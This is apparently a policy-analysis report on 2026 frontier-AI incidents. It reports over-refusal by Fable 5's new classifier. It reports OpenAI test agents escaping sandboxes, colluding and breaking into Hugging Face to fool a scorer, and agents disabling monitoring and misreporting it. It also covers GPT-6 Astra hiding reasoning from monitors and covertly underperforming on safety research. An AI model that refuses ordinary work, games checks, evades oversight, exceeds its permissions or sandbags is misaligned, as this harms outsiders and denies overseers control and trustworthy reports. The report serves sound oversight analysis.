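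A user's nationality was also a poor indicator of danger. The order would have let an American criminal keep using Fable 5 but not a British hospital. It did not distinguish allies from adversaries, or requests to repair software from requests to attack it. Rozenshtein noted that restricting Anthropic's foreign employees might even deny access to some of the researchers who could fix the model's safeguards. Lutnick's letter of 26 June removed that problem for Mythos 5 by exempting Anthropic's foreign staff and the foreign employees of approved organisations.

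Lawyers doubted that the department had this power. The regulation it cited concerns military-intelligence uses in a limited set of countries, including Russia and China, but the order covered foreigners from every country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argued that users receive the model's answers but never its weights or code, and that the export-control bureau had long treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules. Rozenshtein thought the legal theory at least plausible, especially for answers that would help someone build cyberattack tools. But he pointed out that the House had passed a bill in January to extend export law to remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought the law did not already cover it. The company Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June, a week before the department lifted it.

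On 18 June, four House members from both parties sent Lutnick twelve questions in a letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked whether the dangerous ability was unique to these models, whether the department had tested rivals against the same standard, and what Anthropic would have to do to restore access, all of which a company facing a recall would also need to know.

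The shutdown lasted about 18 days, after the public had been able to use Fable 5 for three. Anthropic said it had deployed the model to hundreds of millions of people. They could still use Opus 4.8 or a competitor's model, and few businesses can have come to depend on Fable 5 so quickly, so a recall after six months would have done far more damage. The loss was more serious for the organisations using Mythos 5 to repair their software. Nearly 150 security leaders signed an open letter, organised by Stamos, asking the administration to reverse the order. In Europe, politicians used the episode to argue against depending on American AI. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* reported a warning from the French presidential candidate Bruno Retailleau that a nation dependent on American AI "can be unplugged overnight".

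All this was possible only because Anthropic held the sole copies of the weights. If it had published them, the order could not have reached the copies people had already downloaded. The export rules might not have applied either, since they exempt some software already in wide circulation. Krikorian, the chief technology officer of Mozilla, said that an export control works only on something "that lives in one place". Around the week of the ban, two Chinese companies released open models, Kimi K2.7-Code and GLM-5.2. Krikorian did not claim that they equalled Mythos. But Kimi K2.7 could do what Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to do, so suspending Fable 5 left that ability available in other models that the government could not reach.

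### The restored model and its critics

Anthropic trained a new classifier to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report, and said that it blocked the technique more than 99% of the time. Even so, if each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, a user would have an even chance of succeeding within 69 attempts. Real attempts are not independent, and dozens of them from one person would be easier to detect. Anthropic added that what did get through was not detailed enough to help an attacker. It also said that researchers at the Commerce Department's AI testing centre judged both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong, which is hard to reconcile with the department's decision to force the model offline.

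Anthropic admitted that the new classifier also flagged more harmless requests, particularly during ordinary programming. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that users complained within days that Fable 5 would not answer basic biology questions and handed more of their coding work to Opus 4.8. Anthropic promised to improve the filters over the following weeks.

Moussouris had predicted this result. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, she argued that defenders' daily work consists of routine coding and debugging, and that most organisations will never qualify for Mythos 5. Attackers can turn to foreign and open-weight models that have no such filters. She compared the restrictions to the 1990s export controls on strong encryption, which led companies to ship weak encryption that criminals could break.

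Her complaint is fair, although she may overstate the harm. Opus 4.8 still answers blocked requests, and Anthropic had found that it could identify the same flaws as Fable 5 in Amazon's examples. On tasks like those, the stricter filter makes little difference to defenders or attackers, so the main effect of the change may have been to secure the government's consent. On harder tasks, where Fable 5 is better, both lose something, and which side loses more depends on how many defenders can get into the restricted programme.

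### The GPT-5.6 preview

While Fable 5 was still offline, the White House asked OpenAI to limit the launch of its next model, GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called it the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before release. The request came from two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology, which were still working out how to test new models.

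OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June it offered GPT-5.6 to around 20 organisations approved by the government, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. DW reported that the company described its cooperation as voluntary but said this kind of government process should not become the long-term default. The restriction lasted about two weeks, and OpenAI set the public release for 9 July.

A White House official then denied that the government had cleared the model, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that the timing of releases was entirely up to companies (Axios' *Scoop* (2026)). This was formally true, because Trump's order of 2 June ruled out mandatory licensing. But OpenAI had just seen a competitor lose its best model in an evening, and Kessler told the House committee in July that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the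 models" if they did not follow the voluntary route. A company could refuse such a request, but only at considerable risk.

The preview was much better for users than the Fable 5 order. It delayed a model they did not yet have, whereas the order removed one they were already using. The preview also gave testers time to find faults before millions of people had access. But the administration still had no finished framework when it made the request, so OpenAI could not know in advance what would satisfy the administration, and outsiders could not judge whether the two weeks had made the release any safer.

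## The Hugging Face intrusion: harm from a model that was never released

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack when some of them broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. The model behind most of the intrusion was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. OpenAI's staff had seen warning signs since late May, but the company did not realise that its models had attacked Hugging Face until nine days after they got in.

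### The test and the intrusion

OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym, which has 898 tasks that each require a model to find a way to exploit a software flaw. OpenAI runs such tests to learn how dangerous a model is and what safeguards it needs before launch. The agents taking the test worked in sandboxes without direct internet access, but on 8 July some of them got past this isolation. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face's internal systems, looking for material that would help them pass.

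On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) attributed the attack to a combination of models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and "an even more capable pre-release model". A week later, it said the pre-release model was an internal prototype, not its next product. The *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2026), published in August, attributed most of the intrusion to the prototype. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol repeated part of the attack and copied some rows of a private dataset into a public one. These test copies lacked the full safeguards planned for the public version of GPT-5.6, which was scheduled to launch on 9 July, the same week as their attack.

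OpenAI invited three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, which both study AI risk, to investigate the agents' behaviour. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them cooperated when they should have worked separately, and about 700 joined the attack. Hugging Face's own timeline, which the security expert Bruce Schneier quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), covers about 17,600 actions, most of which failed, over four and a half days, or one every 22 seconds on average.

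Hugging Face concluded that the agents were trying to steal the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues found instead that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. The agents could already produce the required answers by cheating, but expected the scorer to reject answers obtained that way. The second explanation rests on better evidence, because it draws on the agents' messages and about 1,300 records of their reasoning. OpenAI's scorer did not check how an agent had found its answer, so the attack could not have improved the agents' scores.

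The outside investigation has limits. Its three members spent six days at OpenAI, mostly studied events from 7 to 13 July, and relied heavily on AI tools to read the records. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but they wrote that the report discloses any removal important to their conclusions. They did not examine how OpenAI had handled the earlier warnings, so the public account of those warnings depends largely on OpenAI.

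### Six weeks of warnings

The table counts days from 11 July, when the agents first obtained data from Hugging Face's production systems, the computers that run its live service.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days from the breach |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team sees an agent communicating without permission, and cases of forbidden internet access | 46 before |
| 27 June | Staff trace a security alert to ExploitGym but let the test continue | 14 before |
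| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after agents overload an internal service | 6 before |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests | 4 before |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again | 3 before |
| 11 July | Agents breach Hugging Face | 0 |
| 13 July | The intrusion ends | 2 after |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses it, without knowing whose model was responsible | 5 after |
| 19 July | An alert leads OpenAI to investigate its agents | 8 after |
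| 20 July | OpenAI links them to Hugging Face | 9 after |
| 21 July | OpenAI admits its involvement publicly | 10 after |

The team that noticed the problem in May had found both behaviours that later made the attack possible. Stopping the affected training then might have done more good than any later step, because the prototype was still learning. According to OpenAI, the agents that resumed contact with one another in July had trained while the earlier loopholes were open.

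On 27 June responders found that agents in the test were communicating and probing OpenAI's internal network. The staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. Their advice is easier to understand because hacking tests are supposed to produce suspicious activity, but the agents were supposed to attack the targets in their tasks, not OpenAI's own network. This looks like the clearest missed chance, since staff had identified the right test, could have stopped it with little disruption, and had two weeks to act.

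OpenAI reacted more strongly on 5 July. After finding that agents had gained administrator control of an internal service, its investigators took the service offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and closed the security holes they knew about. The tests resumed two days later, and agents were back on the internet the day after that. OpenAI had fixed the known flaws but not the agents' tendency to look for new ones. The leaders handling the incident did not realise how extensively the agents had been cooperating, although staff had seen signs of it in May and June. Suspending the tests until someone had worked out why the agents kept breaking out would probably have prevented the attack.

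Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself. OpenAI contacted the company on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about whether its own data was safe.

OpenAI finally acted after an alert about separate activity, in which agents were attacking its own network. If the agents had stopped after leaving Hugging Face, OpenAI might have taken longer to discover its part in the intrusion. Hugging Face might have worked it out first, because it had found the name of an OpenAI server in its evidence. OpenAI's statement on 21 July that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally" was therefore accurate but incomplete.

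OpenAI told Hugging Face the same day it found out, and told the public a day later. Shutting everything down took longer. By 23 July staff had reported that every task using the prototype's family of models had stopped, but on 29 July they found another version still running.

OpenAI has been slightly inconsistent about how much blame it accepts for the delay. In its technical report, it admits that some early signals "could have" led to an earlier response. In the summary published the same day, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), it says they "should have", which fits the record better.

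### Why the agents kept going

OpenAI deliberately reduced the safeguards for the test because it wanted to measure the most its models could do, and a model that refuses to hack scores badly on a hacking test however skilled it is. But this reason applies only to safeguards that block hacking. OpenAI also left out the instructions that tell its commercial models to stay within bounds, and an automatic reviewer that checks risky actions before they happen. In later experiments, the models were more than 100 times less likely to attack systems outside the test when OpenAI used its normal commercial setup.

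A reduction of that size matters a great deal when a company runs thousands of agents. Suppose that there are 20,000 and that each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of breaking out. The chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.9999^20,000 ≈ 86%.

If each agent is 100 times less likely to break out, the chance falls to about 2%. The calculation treats the agents as independent, but in July they shared what they had found, so one agent's success could help hundreds of others.

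OpenAI could also have monitored the agents without spoiling the test. It already had automatic monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes down while it works, but it did not run them on these tests. Some agents wrote that the attack was probably unauthorised, then continued with it. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach.

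Training had also rewarded cheating. Reinforcement learning can strengthen methods that the developer never intended, a problem researchers call reward hacking. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It gained access to the original anyway, copied it and received a high reward. OpenAI found that this kind of cheating became more common during training that contributed to the prototype, as did the more serious kinds of forbidden communication between agents.

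The test gave agents a reason to cheat. Of the 898 tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and some of these may have been impossible. These unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another, so each was about 47 times as likely to come up as one of the others. OpenAI had also let some agents work for far longer than its products allow, and agents that worked longer were more likely to join the forbidden cooperation. Removing the unsolved tasks would have left OpenAI with less information about its best models, but the company could have rewarded agents for reporting that a task seemed impossible, as it has since begun to do.

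The remaining cause was organisational. One team saw the behaviour in May, on-call staff saw it in June, and the leaders who approved the restart in July did not know what it meant. OpenAI has not explained in detail why the information did not reach them. It has promised clearer rules about when staff must report a concern and who may stop or restart a test. For the most severe alerts, staff must now pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

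OpenAI also paused some training for two weeks in August and tightened the isolation of its tests. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* recommended similar, familiar measures, such as isolating anything that runs code and limiting what each set of credentials can do. But Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reported researchers' view that better security controls alone would not prevent similar incidents as agents improve. Both points seem right. OpenAI's isolation had obvious weaknesses, but a model that has learned to look for loopholes will also look for them in the tightened isolation.

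### What the agents reached

| Organisation | What agents reached | What they apparently left untouched |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 41 production servers, with full control of at least one; internal credentials; four private code repositories; five customer datasets; some records of search queries | Other customers' content; public models and datasets; published software packages |
| OpenAI | Administrator control of part of its research systems; 956 stored secrets, such as credentials | Customer data; the working of its products |
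| Other services | Four user accounts on four services | The underlying services, as far as OpenAI has found |

The five customer datasets all seemed related to ExploitGym or a similar test. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reported 956 secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's own security monitoring.

The known harm was modest for such a deep intrusion. Hugging Face had to rebuild servers, replace credentials, hire outside investigators and warn its users, but it found no sign of tampering with the models people download from it. Tampering would have been far worse, because many other companies build products on those models. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's analysis, said that the agent had run every destructive cloud command only as a simulation (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*).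 This was fortunate, because OpenAI had no control that guaranteed it.

The investigation also supports Moussouris's complaint that safeguards such as Fable 5's obstruct defenders. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with Anthropic's models, but they refused much of the work because the records contained real attack code. Hugging Face then used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, instead.

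### What OpenAI found afterwards

At first OpenAI saw the intrusion mainly as a security breach. It later concluded that the attack was part of a wider pattern of models using forbidden methods on difficult tasks, according to *OpenAI models posted user images online in latest security episode* (Mills, 2026). By late September, OpenAI, outside researchers and the Australian government had disclosed more than 15 incidents involving OpenAI's agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI works to understand full scope of agent activity*. Many of them were far less serious than the attack on Hugging Face.

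In one case, agents took images that people had uploaded to ChatGPT and sent them to image-hosting websites. OpenAI found 53 instances. It had been using the images in training because the users had not opted out, and had first put them through a process meant to remove names and other identifying details. The links did not appear in public listings, and hosting companies had removed most of the images by 25 September, but some were still online. OpenAI would not say whether any of the images showed real people.

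Agents also entered an Australian government health-data portal in June. OpenAI discovered this in August and told the government on 10 September by emailing a general inbox. The warning came between 10 and 15 weeks after the intrusion and at least ten days after OpenAI learned of it. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the intrusion public at the United Nations later that month and said he had told Sam Altman that reporting it this way was unacceptable.

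In a third case, agents wrote about 18,000 posts on a dormant German wiki. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reported that OpenAI had kept quiet about the posts for weeks. The company told reporters that it had classed them as misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend, and had followed its security procedures only for the Hugging Face intrusion (The Next Web, *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*). The wiki's owners and users would have had little reason to care about this distinction.

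People familiar with the investigation told Reuters that OpenAI's lawyers had discouraged staff from widening it to look for other cases. OpenAI denies this. On 16 September the company published new disclosure rules and promised to favour openness even when it was unsure how much an incident mattered. It expected its full review to take months.

Other companies had similar problems. Nolan (2026) reported that Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents. In one, Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a test by the British government's AI Security Institute. The Hugging Face attack prompted Google and Meta to search for similar cases, and both found some. These cases suggest that the industry's usual testing methods had become inadequate, although they don't excuse OpenAI for ignoring its own alerts.

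### The run of 20 September

OpenAI's new controls were tested on 20 September, during a training run. An agent had to identify a person from clues, using only a stored copy of the web. When its searches failed, it bypassed the restrictions on internet access and sent questions to a public chatbot. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reported that the monitoring produced an alert and a human reviewer acknowledged it, but the run did not stop automatically as it should have. Staff were unsure whether it was supposed to stop, and they ended it by hand about two and a half hours later.

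Two and a half hours is five times the 30-minute limit OpenAI had announced in August. The limit applies only to the most severe alerts, and it is unclear whether this was one. Even so, two months after the Hugging Face intrusion, staff should have known whether to stop an agent that had reached the internet without permission. At the average rate Hugging Face recorded, an agent in July's attack could have taken about 400 actions in two and a half hours.

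The response to warnings had also improved. In May and June, warnings led to no action for weeks, but in September the monitors raised an alert, a person saw it, and the run ended the same day. OpenAI has not reported any subsequent break-in at another company.

OpenAI then paused all training, testing and tool-based use of its most capable models until it had confirmed the repair and tried to break the new controls. It permanently abandoned the affected training run. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models*, OpenAI admitted that its safety case had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The model did reach the internet, and monitoring detected the attempt, but detection was not enough to stop it.

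OpenAI also said that its training had already penalised this behaviour correctly. If so, the agent broke out despite that penalty, and fixing the rewards that favoured cheating before July will not be enough on its own.

### Was this a release?

OpenAI had not released the prototype in the ordinary sense. No outsider could send it a request, and the agents ran on OpenAI's systems. Schneier compared the intrusion to the Morris worm, a program that escaped its author's control in 1988 and spread across the early internet. The comparison is fair in that both experiments harmed outsiders, but the worm copied itself onto other people's machines, whereas OpenAI could still shut its agents down.

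Keeping the terms apart is also useful in practice, because the two failures need different fixes. A company that launched a model too early needs a better way to decide when to launch, while one whose test escaped containment needs stronger isolation and someone with the authority to stop the test. Treating every testing accident as a release might also make developers reluctant to run dangerous tests, and without those tests they would learn what their models could do only after customers had them.

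Hugging Face's experience supports the opposite view, because the company could not distinguish an unreleased model from a released one that someone was misusing. When it published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, it thought the attacker might be using a jailbroken commercial model or an open-weight one. Many experts assumed that a foreign government was responsible, according to Bailey's *An OpenAI Model Escaped Its Sandbox and Broke Into Another Company* (2026).

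The model may even have been more dangerous because it was unreleased. Developers often add their strongest safeguards shortly before launch, so a model in testing can have the same abilities with fewer restrictions. Staff may also give it access to internal systems that no customer could reach. OpenAI had already seen this problem with another internal model, designed to work alone for very long periods. Its unwanted behaviour appeared only during limited use inside the company. OpenAI concluded that no fixed set of tests can predict everything a model will do, so developers also need close monitoring and a way to pause the model or roll it back.

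The intrusion is probably best described as OpenAI accidentally releasing the model's actions while keeping the model itself. It was not a premature release, because OpenAI had not decided to launch the prototype.

A definition limited to products for customers would exclude this episode. OpenAI did not plan to launch the prototype, so a review done only before launches would not have examined it. Such a definition would also exclude the Australian portal and the user images, even though the people affected had no say in the tests. Bailey argued that none of the frontier-AI laws in California, Illinois or New York would have required OpenAI to report the intrusion.

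A bill in Congress would leave this gap open. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July and cited the Hugging Face intrusion as an example of the danger. But according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, developers would have to report only those serious events that happened "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking a system deliberately to find its weaknesses. The intrusion happened during a structured test, so the bill would not have required a report of it. The bill was drafted before the attack became public, which may explain the mismatch.

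The gap also covers models already on sale, because a developer's staff may use them with more access than customers have. Engadget's *OpenAI's agents disabled their own safety monitoring systems* described two such cases from October 2026. An agent running GPT-6.1 Sol turned off automatic alerts to OpenAI's security team after an employee told it not to send messages about its task. Three days later, an agent running GPT-6 Astra, the model whose launch OpenAI had delayed over the summer, removed a monitoring system while moving a program and told the user it had not. Neither agent harmed an outside company, but both disabled the kind of monitoring that OpenAI had expanded after July to catch further escapes.

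## GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra: delaying and cancelling a release

In August 2026 OpenAI delayed its next model, GPT-6 Astra, because the model might be able to break into well-protected computer systems without human help. By 1 September the company had concluded that Astra could do this, and two days later it released the model with new safeguards and limits on hacking work. Later that month it cancelled the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which was less honest about its actions and more willing to act without permission.

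### OpenAI's two thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) contains the company's rules for models that could cause severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The rules cover biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. In each area, a model reaches the High threshold if it could significantly increase an existing danger, and the Critical threshold if it could create a new kind of danger. The table gives the rules for cyberattacks.

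| | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| What the model can do | Automate whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or automate the discovery and use of valuable flaws | Find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal |
| What OpenAI must do during development | Secure the model, and guard against its own misbehaviour before large-scale internal use | Halt further development until the company has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard |
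| What OpenAI must do before release | Put strong safeguards against misuse in place | Reduce the risk of severe harm sufficiently |

A model rated Critical needs safeguards during development because it could do serious damage from inside the company, as the Hugging Face intrusion had just shown.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, reviews the test results and recommends what to do. Top leadership can accept or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. Testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses, and they treat its score as the minimum the model can do, since other people may later find better ways to use it.

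OpenAI may relax its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection. It must judge that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change, and remain more protective than the rival. These conditions limit how far standards can fall, but if several companies adopted the same clause, one careless release could still lead all of them to lower their standards.

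The framework also lets OpenAI decide what counts as sufficient. *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) argued that companies should not set or judge such thresholds alone, because they have an interest in selling the product. It called for oversight by independent institutions, like those that food and drug makers must satisfy, and for thresholds that include a margin of safety.

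### From 7 August to 3 September

On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for hacking. Staff had concluded this the night before, after several days of tests, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The company paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements, strengthened protection of the model's weights, and began monitoring Astra whenever it worked as an agent. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* reported that OpenAI had voluntarily told the White House about the delay, and that this might be the first time a frontier developer had committed to slowing one of its models because of its hacking ability.

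After the two-week training pause that followed the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI continued smaller experiments but kept its largest planned run on hold. The new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, before formally deciding whether Astra was Critical.

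It is debatable whether OpenAI followed its own rule. On a strict reading, the company should have halted all development of Astra until it had written down what a Critical standard required. OpenAI could reply that on 7 August it had only failed to rule out the Critical level, and that it immediately set new security requirements and stopped the work that did not meet them. But the company had written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model became Critical, and on 18 August it was still planning that update. Ziosi and colleagues explain that in established risk management, an organisation sets its criteria for acceptable risk before comparing the evidence with them, whereas OpenAI was partly doing both at once.

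On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model was Critical. Astra had scored 100% on a public test of writing exploits for known flaws. Because the model might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious, recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs website code. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol and also found two unreported flaws. In expert-led tests, it took control of a computer through a well-protected browser when the browser opened a file, and it turned an ordinary user's access to a well-protected operating system into full control.

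OpenAI released Astra two days later. Ordinary users could get help with defensive tasks such as checking code for security problems, but not with creating exploits, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. A small group of testers got the advanced hacking functions, and OpenAI planned to extend these to more defenders through a restricted programme called Daybreak Blue. As with Anthropic's Fable 5, the model released to the public had dangerous abilities and relied on safeguards to block them.

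### The evidence for releasing Astra

OpenAI argued that Astra was harder to misuse than GPT-5.6 Sol and less likely to misbehave on its own. The table shows the main results from OpenAI's announcement and its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused forbidden hacking requests disguised as jailbreaks | 59% | 91.5% | The model alone, without the product's extra filters |
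| Attacked planted targets outside its task | 56% | 0% | Very hard hacking tasks, without the usual safeguards |
| Tried to get round an automatic reviewer that had blocked an action | 5% | 0% | Simulated office work |
| Tried to get round a warning or access restriction | 64% | 19% | Simulated office work, mostly with low stakes |
| Received a flag for serious misbehaviour | 73 tasks | 34 tasks | Simulated repeats of 54,218 coding tasks from inside OpenAI |

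The jailbreak result probably exaggerates the improvement. Other AI models had written the attacks to defeat earlier GPT models, so Sol was bound to do badly. However, half of the attacks in the system card's fixed jailbreak tests came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used in training Astra, which suggests that Astra had not just learned to resist familiar attacks. About one request in twelve still got past Astra's own refusals, although an attacker would also have had to get past the product's filters.

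For the test with planted targets, OpenAI took the hardest tasks from ExploitGym, the benchmark its agents were attempting when they attacked Hugging Face. It hid a second copy of the answer in nearby systems that the model was not supposed to attack. Sol attacked those systems in more than half of the runs. Astra never did, and it solved 1.3% of the tasks legitimately. OpenAI had not trained Astra on traps like these, though it had penalised cheating in other tasks. The company published different figures for Sol, including 55.4% in the system card and 48% in the launch post, but all of them are far above Astra's rate of zero.

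Astra did not always respect limits, even though it made no attacks in this test, which had only two kinds of planted target. In another test, the AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult hacking challenges in a simulation where internet access seemed to have been left on by mistake. When the instructions did not mention the internet, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs (12%). In some runs, it invented false identities and offered useful code to an open-source project so that the maintainers would later accept malicious code. When the instructions forbade internet access more explicitly, it attacked outside targets in only 2 of 500 runs.

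Astra often suspected, sometimes correctly, that the institute's environment was fake, so its attacks may be weak evidence of what it would do in real life. The same doubt applies to its good results. Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, found that Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of one task, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. But at the highest reasoning setting, Astra mentioned in about half of Apollo's tests that it might be under evaluation. Apollo had only three days for its work and concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way.

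### Reasoning that is harder to monitor

OpenAI relied on automatic monitors of Astra's chain of thought and actions to stop it if it misbehaved. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of the launch, reported that this monitoring had become harder. Astra could control what it wrote in its chain of thought better than Sol could, and it was less likely to write anything incriminating. When researchers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected, and its sabotage sometimes went undetected too. It could also solve harder problems without writing down any reasoning, which would leave the monitors with only its actions to judge.

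OpenAI released Astra anyway because the model had evaded monitoring mainly when told to and broke rules less often than Sol overall. The company also found no sign that Astra could hide complicated reasoning inside innocent-looking text, so a plan that required a lot of thought would probably still leave traces in what the model wrote.

This is a reasonable argument, but some of the evidence for Astra's good behaviour came from the reasoning that had become less informative. In the simulation of 54,218 coding tasks, OpenAI judged misbehaviour from the chain of thought, so a model that wrote fewer incriminating things would receive fewer flags even if it behaved no better. This could explain part of the drop from 73 flags to 34, but not the result with planted targets, which depended on what the models did.

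Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, was "deeply worried" by the trend and said that monitoring the chain of thought had no good substitute, according to Transformer's *OpenAI claims GPT-6 Astra, launched on Thursday, is “the world’s most intelligent and aligned model”*. OpenAI warned that if later models continued the trend, it would soon be much less confident that it could detect many kinds of misbehaviour.

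### Covert underperformance on safety research

On 4 November OpenAI reported that Astra sometimes did worse work on safety research without telling the researchers. It abandoned working solutions, added unnecessary steps, and reported obstacles that did not exist or that it had created. One project to study sabotage by AI models made no progress for days, then advanced quickly once the researcher switched to another model.

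To test whether the subject of the work mattered, OpenAI gave Astra pairs of coding tasks that differed only in their names, comments and documentation. One version looked like safety research and the other like research to make AI more capable. Astra completed about 10% of a hidden list of requirements in the safety version and 16% in the other. GPT-5.6 Sol did almost equally well on both.

*OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, a Chinese news report from IT之家, described how OpenAI looked for the cause by removing different groups of runs from the results.

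| Runs left out | Remaining gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| None | 6 |
| Open refusals | 5 |
| Also those in which the chain of thought showed a decision to hold back secretly | 4.7 |
| Also those in which the chain of thought showed even brief ethical doubt | 0.75 |

The last row suggests that the model did less when it had doubts about a task, usually without writing down any decision to do so. Many safety tasks look harmful on the surface. For example, researchers may need to train a model to evade monitors in order to build better ones. A general instruction to be careful widened the gap by half, which also fits this explanation. The gap had grown from almost nothing over the course of reinforcement learning. One of the automatic graders OpenAI examined rated secretly reduced effort above both open refusal and complete work, but OpenAI could not establish that this grader had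 caused the problem.

OpenAI found no evidence that Astra was underperforming as part of a plan to hide its abilities or obstruct safety research. In *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, the newsletter writer thezvi still considered silent sabotage of safety research perhaps the most fundamental kind of misalignment. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, thought safety tasks resembled forbidden ones closely enough to make the model reluctant, but not enough to make it refuse. The researcher Neel Nanda replied to such explanations that a well-behaved model would tell the user it did not want to help. Both can be right, since the results are no more reliable if the cause is innocent. A researcher who doesn't know the model has held back may conclude that a good method does not work.

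The problem was rare in everyday use, as far as OpenAI could see. When employees asked for safety work, Astra's chain of thought showed a decision to secretly hold back in 0.25% of cases, compared with 0.11% for capabilities work. OpenAI thought the true rate for safety work could be higher, because most of the gap in its experiment remained after it removed the runs showing such a decision.

### Was Astra's release premature?

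IT之家 reported that researchers inside OpenAI first noticed the problem on 20 August, two weeks before the launch. If so, the company released what it called its most aligned model to date after some of its staff had found that the model did not do their work properly. This resembles the GPT-4o update of April 2025, when OpenAI gave good test scores more weight than the impressions of people who had used the model.

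The comparison is limited because GPT-4o's fault directly affected the public, whereas Astra's mainly affected safety researchers, many of whom worked at OpenAI and were using the model before its release. Delaying the launch would not have protected them. The finding also does not show that Astra's safeguards against criminal hackers, the main reason for the August delay, were weak. In late August, OpenAI may also have had only scattered complaints, which are hard to distinguish from ordinary failures on difficult tasks.

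But the finding does weaken the other half of the case for release, that Astra behaved well and monitors would catch it if it did not. Astra had concealed its lack of effort, and the monitors had mostly failed to flag it. The AI Security Institute had also tested for sabotage of safety research before the launch and found none. These failures mean that OpenAI knew less about the model's behaviour than its test scores suggested. Astra would not necessarily go unnoticed if it attacked a company's systems, since a real attack leaves more evidence than a half-finished coding task.

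The release looks defensible with respect to misuse but somewhat premature with respect to alignment. OpenAI could have described the researchers' complaints at launch, even without an explanation for them. Safety researchers elsewhere would then have known to check Astra's work two months earlier.

### Why OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but cancelled it in late September. *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026) summarises a Wall Street Journal report based partly on an interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. The new version was less lazy than its predecessor, but it was not always honest about what it had done. It also carried out tasks without asking the user's permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services when this might be unsafe.

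Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within the limits of its task and getting it to persist through obstacles. For example, a cautious model that can't open a file it needs may give up too early, while a persistent one may look for someone else's password.

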